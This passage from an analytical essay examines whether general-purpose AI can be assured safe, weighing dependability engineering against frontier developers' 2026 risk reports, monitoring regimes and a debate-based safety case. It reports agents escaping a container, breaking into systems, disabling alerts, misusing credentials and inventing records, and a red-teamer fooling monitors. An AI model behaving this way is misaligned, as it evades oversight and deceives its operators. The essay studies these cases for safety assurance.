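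Suppose shops, wholesalers and a manufacturer all use AI agents to order stock, and each agent doubles any rise in demand as a safety margin. A 10% rise in sales becomes a 20% rise in orders to the wholesalers, a 40% rise in orders to the manufacturer and an 80% rise in the manufacturer's orders for raw materials. Every agent has followed its instructions, so a guard that checks one agent against those instructions would detect no fault. Human buyers can produce similar swings, but they usually act more slowly, which leaves time for them to ask one another questions.

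*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) raises the same concern about AI in critical infrastructure, where small disruptions can spread through a network and grow into outages. Minor examples may already exist. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz describes a rise in computer outages in November 2026 that organisations mostly blamed on overload from AI or on hurried security patches. He is somewhat sarcastic about their explanations and does not independently investigate the causes.

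Bloomfield and Rushby say that protective mechanisms must reduce tight coupling and interactive complexity. Their own layered designs do not obviously meet this condition, because each added guard or selector can interact with the other parts. Simpler measures may help more. In the stock example, a one-day delay on unusually large orders would give people time to notice the pattern without needing to understand the model. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a rival school that studies "high reliability organisations", which operate hazardous technology with few accidents. Perrow's theory therefore gives companies a reason to examine how their AI systems are connected, but they cannot use it to predict how often accidents will happen.

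### Can anyone guard AGI?

In their long report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that for AGI it is "infeasible to guard these systems", and they look to aligning the AI's goals instead. A few months after its last revision, they published the position paper in which they argue that people should stop trying to align AI models. It cites the report as the fuller account of their views and does not withdraw the earlier passage.

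The two statements are compatible if they apply to different systems. Guards are the better choice for a car or a logistics tool, and alignment is the option left when guards no longer work. A future AGI might also have the checkable world model that Bloomfield and Rushby hope for, and the goals of a system that people can inspect may be easier to align.

If AGI turns out to be as opaque as current models, the two statements together imply that nobody could guard it or align it. Engineers in the dependability tradition usually keep a hazardous system out of service if nobody can assure it.

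The advice to stop working on alignment is harder to reconcile with the report than the engineering is. If the safety of AGI will depend on its goals, researchers need methods for shaping and checking those goals before anyone builds it, and today's models are the obvious place to develop those methods. The advice therefore depends on a forecast that AGI is so distant, or so different from today's models, that the work would be wasted.

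### Resilience and "fairly general" AI

For harms that guards cannot prevent, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, a system's capacity to return to its original state after a shock. They distinguish resilience to events engineers designed for from resilience to events they ignored or never imagined. Suppose every hospital in a region uses the same AI scheduling service, which runs in two data centres. The second centre protects the hospitals if the first loses power, but not if the model starts making harmful mistakes, because both centres run the same model. Hospitals with different suppliers, or with staff who can still schedule by hand, would cope better.

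Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this second kind of resilience, which relies on more varied systems with more spare resources, may be more expensive and less well suited to expected shocks. A hospital manager who never sees the unexpected event will be tempted to remove the spare staff.

They also want people to watch for effects on society, including chronic risks such as a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Their main concern is AFGI ("Artificial Fairly General Intelligence" or "Fairly Good Intelligence"), which the position paper defines as AI only a little more powerful than the systems of 2025, acting together with people. Such AI could put people out of work by being just good enough to replace them. It could also lower the quality of work because it isn't very good, or spread mediocre information that leaves people overconfident and mistrustful. They argue that imperfect AI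 is enough to cause these harms, even without malicious users.

One advantage of this thesis is that it does not depend on whether AGI arrives. But social monitoring provides much weaker evidence than a guard's sensors do. If unemployment rises, AI may be one cause among many, and there is no comparable society without AI for comparison. Monitoring can warn governments that something is wrong, but it can't support a claim that a harm will stay below a stated rate.

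Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the focus on long-term existential risks "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture". They give no evidence for this in their two-page paper. Addressing long-term risks also overlaps in practice with addressing everyday ones, because limiting what an agent can reach reduces both everyday damage and the damage from a much more capable system.

Resilience has a limit that Bloomfield and Rushby state themselves: it does not apply to existential or irreversible risks. People can recover from a harm only if:

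time to detect it + time to respond < time until it becomes irreversible

Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of a harm from which nobody can recover. A possible case appeared in early December 2026, when Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They were responding to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, though he said the situation was not yet clear. If the old encryption has become unsafe, replacing it will protect new messages but cannot restore the secrecy of messages that an attacker has already copied and decrypted.

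Some preparations can still help with irreversible harms if people make them early enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preserving the physical and institutional conditions that people would need to contain an AI, and making society able to survive the containment measures. For example, a government might hesitate to shut down data centres that hospitals and power companies depend on, but would be freer to act if those services could run without the data centres.

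This adds to Bloomfield and Rushby's brief suggestion that the response to an existential threat would come from outside the system, through "coordinated destructive resistance". People can destroy or disconnect machines only if they act in time and can live without those machines. The 2026 paper describes its resilience measures as highly tractable. That may be true of backup power and manual procedures, but it is less clear for measures against an AI that could anticipate the attempt to contain it.

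### Are AGI and existential threats remote?

The position paper calls these threats remote because AGI requires "real intelligence" and current technology is "a long way from delivering that". Bloomfield and Rushby are more careful in the long report, where they describe true AGI as "not yet in sight" and its timing as "unknowable", and concede that it might arrive soon.

Some evidence from late 2026 counts against the confident version of the argument. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Human researchers still controlled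 the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in the formal language Lean. If the proof holds, current technology can solve hard problems, and the real intelligence that Bloomfield and Rushby say it lacks would have to be something else, such as reliable judgment in unfamiliar situations.

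There is evidence that current systems do lack some of that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and real work is messier. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about both testing and AGI. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR measured the acceleration.

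Forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts, including a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the annual *State of AI Report*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, from Tom's Guide, covers an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

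| Forecaster, with date in 2026 | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |
| *State of AI Report*, October | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

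The institute's median is based on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and its panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast within days of that report and warn that their quick analysis may contain errors. Hassabis leads a company that is trying to build AGI, and has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. In December 2025 he still put AGI five to ten years away, and in April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems.

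In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives the AI Futures Project's milestone less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but not far less. He also describes a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's view is far from a consensus, but he is a specialist, and his warning directly contradicts the claim that existential threats are remote.

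Forecasts of shorter timelines have been somewhat more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But a good record over 18 months does not show who will be right about the next ten years.

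Forecasts disagree too much for a safety argument to treat AGI as remote, and Bloomfield and Rushby's word "unknowable" fits the evidence better. An engineer who leaves a hazard out of the analysis needs to show that it is not credible. If an assessor gives AGI only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, leaving it out means accepting a 5% chance of having no plan for a system that, by Bloomfield and Rushby's account, nobody can guard. They suggest exceptional assurance for existential risks, so they cannot dismiss such a risk on the basis of a contested forecast.

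They also argue that humanity's power comes more from cooperation, society and culture than from intelligence. This is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident also communicated and worked together. They got past their container, though no one claimed they were AGI. Guarding an AI may therefore get gradually harder as its capability and access increase, well before it meets any agreed definition of general intelligence.

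### What follows for each kind of use

The argument applies fully to critical control, such as running a reactor or a chemical plant. Operators should base the safety claim on an assured guard that uses no AI and that the model cannot disable. They should also check what different sites share. If ten plants use the same model and receive updates on the same day, one bad update can push all ten towards their limits at once. Operators should therefore stagger the updates and ensure each plant can run without the model. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) suggests indicators that show operators whether the AI's behaviour is normal, degraded, abnormal or unsafe. These help people who may have to take over, but the guard should not depend on them.

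A company that builds a specific application, such as a tool for hospital notes or deliveries, knows enough about its setting to analyse the hazards. It should consider both the harm the model's errors could cause and the harm someone could do with its correct outputs. Where users can notice and reverse the harm, statistical testing and a partly reliable AI checker may be enough. Where they cannot, the company needs an assured check on that action or should leave the action to a person.

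With open-ended agents, developers can justify strong claims only about specific restrictions, such as which files an agent can open or where it can send money, and not a general claim that the agent will behave well. A sensible default is to let an agent make reversible changes but require approval of the exact action before any permanent one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that containment has to cover the network around the agent, including other agents that it might persuade or exploit. A company that cannot describe that network should give the agent a narrower job.

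Bloomfield and Rushby advise regulators to focus on deployed systems and their applications. This advice does not suit models used only inside a laboratory, such as the unreleased models behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. A regulator who waited for a public product would miss these models, even though they may write the code and run the experiments that produce the next model.

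The dependability argument still implies that these laboratories should treat internal use as deployment and prepare an assurance case before giving a model access to their systems. A developer knows the model's setting inside its own laboratory because it chose the machines, permissions and tasks. It can therefore do the hazard analysis itself, asking for example whether an agent could alter its own monitoring, copy a model's parameters to an outside machine or insert a flaw into its successor's training.

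## Do frontier developers' alignment arguments answer it?

A laboratory preparing an assurance case for its own use of a model has to explain why the model will not misuse its access. Since October 2025, frontier developers have tried to do this in several long published documents. Most contain an alignment argument, which uses the goals and dispositions a model acquired in training to infer that it is safe. These documents are the most serious attempts so far to assure a general-purpose model directly, so they are a good test of Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that nobody can do so.

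### Four demands

The case that Bloomfield and Rushby make against direct assurance implies four demands on anyone who claims it for a model:

1. The developer names the harms that the argument covers and says how often each would be tolerable.
2. The developer has a reason to expect few faults before testing starts. That reason comes from knowing how the model works, or why its training would produce the right behaviour.
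3. The evidence comes from conditions like those of use, with the same tools, permissions and kinds of request.
4. People with no stake in the answer look for flaws in the argument, and the developer either resolves each flaw or claims less confidence.

The argument must also specify a setting, because a safety case covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

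### Anthropic's eight claims

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions of their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The company's second regular risk report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

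Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* builds its misalignment argument from eight claims, paraphrased here.

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Dispositions |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Dispositions |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Dispositions |
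| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Limits and monitoring |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Limits and monitoring |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Hazard analysis |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Tampering by people |

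A covert capability would let a model do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour in almost all circumstances, and context-dependent misalignment only in some.

The third and sixth claims work together like a primary system and its guard. The risk is the chance that the model is pervasively misaligned, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The risk is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were really 10%, the risk would be 4%. On these numbers the safeguards remove only 60% of the risk, so most of the confidence comes from the claim about dispositions. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic relies more heavily on its safeguards.

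The multiplication also requires the second figure to be the chance that the safeguards fail against a misaligned model, which may be higher than their ordinary failure rate. If a flaw in the company's training methods made one Claude model misaligned, the same flaw might have affected another Claude model monitoring it.

Anthropic does well on the first half of the first demand, because it names pathways to harm and treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. But it gives its overall conclusion only as "low", and an assessor can't tell from that whether to expect one catastrophe in a hundred such deployments or one in a million. When the same evidence can support two neighbouring ratings, the ratings are too coarse to compare with a tolerable rate.

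### Why expect a model to have no hidden goals?

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that the models do not have unknown pervasive misalignment. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on its earlier models and its experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially. It also argues that the training these models received was somewhat unlikely to produce such misalignment, and reports that the alignment assessment of the finished models found no sign of it. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had already cited the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research.

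The first three lines are meant to provide the prior confidence that the mathematics of testing requires. They resemble the argument that a product is probably free of faults because similar products were, which holds only if the products are comparable. Successive Claude models differ in ways that matter here, since Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

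The lines of evidence also overlap. Suppose a severely misaligned model had a one in five chance of looking reassuring on each of the four lines. If the lines were independent, it would have a one in 625 chance of looking reassuring on all of them. But the clean record of earlier models depends on assessments like the one the newest model has passed. If all those assessments miss the same problems, the record and the newest assessment count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the chance is nearer one in 125.

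None of this provides the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby want, because it describes how models have turned out and not why they must turn out that way. Still, if a company tries hard to produce hidden goals and finds it difficult, that is some reassurance, because finding it easy would be good reason to worry.

The company's records made it harder to meet the third demand, that evidence should come from conditions like those of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August it discovered that the search had left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had therefore published its February rating without knowing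 about that case.

Claude had been told in these tests that it was in a simulation, so the cases are weaker evidence of its dispositions. They are better evidence of how easily a developer can overlook relevant information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. This search was far more thorough, but the reviewer was a model from the family under investigation.

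A report also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, after the period that the August report covers. The earlier evidence applies to a new model only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, with mixed verdicts. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, concluded that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's May 2026 review was more critical of a different section of the February report. Anthropic argued there that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

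In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that the reviewers question the method but affirm that the risk is low.

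A reviewer can consistently believe that a model is probably safe, perhaps because it doesn't seem capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and still find that the developer's argument does not establish this. An assurance case has to justify its conclusion as well as reach the right one. A reviewer's general impression of one model will be little help in judging the next if the next is more capable.

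METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. The safeguard is therefore strong only while models write down their plans, so it depends on how the models behave as well as on the monitors.

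Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a correction saying that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. ai.rud.is reports that the company's August document disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block chemical and biological misuse. An external protection can fail without anyone noticing, just as a disposition can. The difference is that engineers can write an alarm that goes off when a classifier stops covering some traffic.

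These disclosures are a point in the company's favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz calls some of the new information alarming, but says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. However, METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's research, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. A co-founder defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster. Both reasons may be good, but the redactions leave the public unable to check that part of the argument.

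### OpenAI's layers

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, 2026). Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, use models taken from training runs to attack their own sandboxes, and keep unalterable records of agents' actions. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which a training run has to stop.

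The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar position. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks carrying it out fully would be a very large improvement.

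OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that during training "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so the company relies heavily on sandboxes and cuts the machines off from the live internet. It says alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important when a model moves into wider use.

OpenAI therefore relies less on containment and more on the model's dispositions in deployment, where the model can do the most, than in training, where it can do the least. This is understandable, since people want a deployed agent to reach real files and websites. But OpenAI then needs to show that its evidence about those dispositions has improved at least as much as its reliance on that evidence has grown.

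Monitoring fills some of the gap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore keep working for about an hour. That is fast enough to save most long experiments, but a secret file can leave a network in seconds, which only a block in advance can prevent.

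In a pilot review, METR and the research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026).

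### How OpenAI measures dispositions

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation and describes three partial substitutes. Fixed evaluations check for known failures, such as evading an explicit prohibition. Observing real work finds failures that nobody planned for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it counted them as Slack messages. Lastly, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour by changing the task after each attempt. These auditors found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

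This is serious work on the third and fourth demands. OpenAI compared test results with behaviour in real use and unexpectedly found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test had not made these models look better than they were, at least for this behaviour. Models that did better on the evaluation also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were somewhat informative even though they did not match the rates in real use.

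The evidence has affected decisions too. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking, according to the company's head of safety systems, whom Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Such tests are useful, but it is easier to show that a model has got worse than to show that it is safe. If a model fails 30 times where its predecessor failed ten, it has got worse on those tests, but a model that never fails them may still fail in situations they did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

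Nothing here gives a reason to expect in advance that faults will be few, and the company does not claim that it does. It expects that evidence that is enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Its rules also do not set a fault rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deployment. It leaves that judgment to the company's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

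### Google DeepMind and arguments from inability

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. A September 2025 revision extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which is a step towards treating internal use as deployment.

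For a model that might work against its operators, the company's approach depends mainly on the model's abilities and on monitoring, and little on its dispositions. While a model cannot reason well enough to undermine human control, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is incapable. Once a model can reason that well, automatic monitoring of its written reasoning may be enough for a time, but the company treats protections for models that people can no longer monitor this way as a research problem.

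In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. They built five tests of whether a model could get around oversight and eleven of whether it understood its own situation. They argued that a model that did badly on both sets would almost certainly be unable to cause such harm. No model they tested reached a worrying level of either ability. This kind of argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it will no longer hold once models become capable enough to do well on the tests.

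### How much confidence does an inability argument give?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases. Their example was an existing template for the claim that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into two narrower claims: that the system would not meaningfully help people carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

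They describe two ways to frame the top claim. A developer can make a strong claim, such as that a model poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it. Or the developer can make a weaker claim, that the chance of damage above some amount is below a stated figure, which it may be able to support better.

Barrett and colleagues then took a small fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways. The "product" method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes independence. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. It gives a lower limit even when the doubts are related. For an overall confidence of 95%, both methods required about 99.3% in every component:

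product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

sum of doubts: 1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 0.95

The same arithmetic shows what happens to longer arguments and higher targets.

| Overall confidence wanted | Needed in each of 7 components | Needed in each of 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.98% |
| 99.9% | 99.986% | 99.998% |

A full safety case has far more than seven components, and some of them are predictions, such as how criminals will use a new model next year. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.9% sure of that. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reaching such figures would be very challenging, and they leave open whether any practical method could support the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

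Part of the difficulty is the source of the probabilities. The researchers had language models play the experts in a Delphi process, in which a panel makes estimates and revises them. Other people can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, which they often cannot do with a committee of human experts. But the procedure may give the same wrong estimates each time, and models tend to share errors.

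Confidence also depends on how the argument is structured. If two arguments supported the same claim, and each was 90% likely to be sound, their combined confidence could reach 99%, provided that they did not fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest studying such structures. They also recommend employing outsiders to attack the safety case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. The result is therefore a reason for caution about long chains of argument, but it does not prove that the method cannot work. It does not automatically favour containment either, because confidence in a sandbox case with fifty assumptions would fall in the same way unless engineers could prove many of them.

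### A direct argument from debate

The most explicit proposal for assuring a model through its training is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent may know more than its supervisors, so they cannot rely on checking its answers and rewarding the true ones.

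In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge with less knowledge decides who has won. Suppose one of them, the agent, reports that a new training method is safe. Its opponent earns a reward for pointing out a flaw, such as an experiment the agent left out, and the judge only has to check that experiment. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the winning strategy is to tell the truth, and training should push the agent towards it.

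Buhl and colleagues rest their safety case on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018 and supported it with a result from the theory of computation. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions than it could alone. Real training does not produce perfect play, so the first claim needs evidence that the agent has explored the available strategies. A model might preserve a dishonest strategy by avoiding honest ones during training, so that it is never rewarded for them. Buhl and colleagues assume guarantees about exploration that nobody yet knows how to provide.

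It is also unproved that the honest debater will win. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The opponent may be right that the conclusion is false and still lose. Human judges also make mistakes, and training would reward arguments that exploit them.

How much depends on the fourth claim varies with the job. Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers and lies in 1% of them. Those 100 lies are tolerable if the project goes wrong only when 500 answers are false, but not if a single false safety result could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The second case is worse if the agent chooses when to lie, because it may save its lies for the answers that matter. Somebody has to arrange the work so that no small set of answers can cause a disaster, by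 repeating important experiments or requiring approval. Even the most direct alignment argument therefore still needs a containing system.

Even so, this sketch comes closer than the risk reports to meeting the demand for understanding. It is an attempt to explain why a particular kind of training would produce honesty, though it does not explain the model's internal workings. Closing the gaps could justify real prior confidence in an opaque model, which Bloomfield and Rushby's second premise appears to rule out. For now the sketch is a research plan, and no developer has an agent that satisfies the four claims.

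### When the container has little left to refuse

Developers can reply that containment gets weaker as agents become more useful. For example, an agent that administers a company's servers needs permission to delete old data. A guard can block access to the payroll records, but it cannot block every deletion without making the agent useless. Whether the agent deletes the right files depends on its competence and dispositions.

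This is the developers' strongest point, because an agent's commercial value comes largely from the authority that a cautious engineer would withhold. It explains why research on dispositions is necessary, but it does not improve the evidence about them. Until that evidence improves, the company still needs to keep copies of the data or have someone approve the list of deletions.

A second reply is that a modest reduction in risk is worth having even if nobody can assure it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept in their long report that much recent work has made AI more reliable, but add that it "does not amount to assurance". Suppose an agent takes a destructive step in one task out of 1,000, and better training halves this rate. If the company responds by giving the agent twice as many tasks of that kind, the expected number of destructive steps stays the same. The gain from alignment lasts only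 if somebody also controls how much authority the agent receives.

### Trust in people and trust in institutions

Developers also have a good argument by analogy. Employers trust accountants, and passengers trust pilots, based on past conduct and character, without inspecting their brains. If conduct and character are enough to trust a person, it seems unfair to demand more of a model that has behaved well in millions of conversations.

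The security specialist Bruce Schneier answers a version of this in his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which depends on knowing someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which lets strangers rely on one another. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust by making people behave predictably whatever their intentions. A taxi passenger can rely on a driver whose character they don't know because the driver has a licence and an employer, and the police can find the car. Schneier worries that people will treat AI services as friends because the services talk like friends. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer to avoid the word "trustworthy" for AI because of its "somewhat anthropomorphic tone".

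The comparison with people partly supports the dependability view, because society puts people with opaque minds in important positions but seldom without a containing system. A bank limits what each cashier can withdraw, counts the money every evening and requires two people to open the vault, so its safety does not rest on the cashiers' honesty. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that trained operators run many critical systems, and an airliner has two pilots, with licences, medical checks and procedures to catch their mistakes.

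We also have better prior evidence about people, because psychologists and employers know a good deal about how they fail, including the effects of fatigue, alcohol and debt. A flaw in a model exists in every copy, whereas one cashier can be dishonest without the others being dishonest too. The risk of losing a job or going to prison can deter a cashier from stealing, but it is unclear what would deter a model in the same way.

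The reply still has some force. Nobody has assured a surgeon or a judge to one failure in a million, and people accept their decisions because the alternatives are worse. A model with a long record in one job, with somebody checking the results, could earn similar trust in that job. The trust would apply only to that job under supervision, as with a newly qualified surgeon, and would not support a general conclusion about the model.

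Social trust in AI also requires institutions that can contradict the developers, and these are new. In October 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that both companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. The companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators see and what reaches the public. Anthropic's first evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. An aircraft regulator would not accept a safety review on those terms as independent. Staff can provide another check, but only if their managers listen. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the companies were not nearly careful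 enough.

### The constitution as a contract

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and OpenAI tests its models against a document called the Model Spec. One can read such a document as a contract with users and the public. They can learn from it what to expect, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a particular action was a violation. This is useful for assurance because people have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures.

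A contract between people works partly because a court can enforce it. In a model, the network that learned the constitution also interprets it and decides whether an action complies. Bloomfield and Rushby criticized developers who rely on fine-tuning to make a model safe, comparing this to a fox guarding the henhouse. The criticism applies equally to a constitution with no outside enforcement.

The comparison with a fox guarding hens is a little unfair, because a well-trained model may have no wish to break its rules. The problem is that the model and its safeguard can fail together, as with the forged invoice. Anthropic seems to recognise this danger. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. But if training went wrong, it may also have failed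 to instil that priority.

A developer can enforce some of the rules from outside the model. Ordinary software can deny an agent access to its own monitor's settings, which turns part of a rule about oversight into a permission that an engineer can check. No permission can enforce a rule about honesty, so a monitor has to judge whether the agent follows it, and that monitor will usually be another model. OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon, including defence against other models. It will then need evidence that the defending models do not share the faults of the models they watch.
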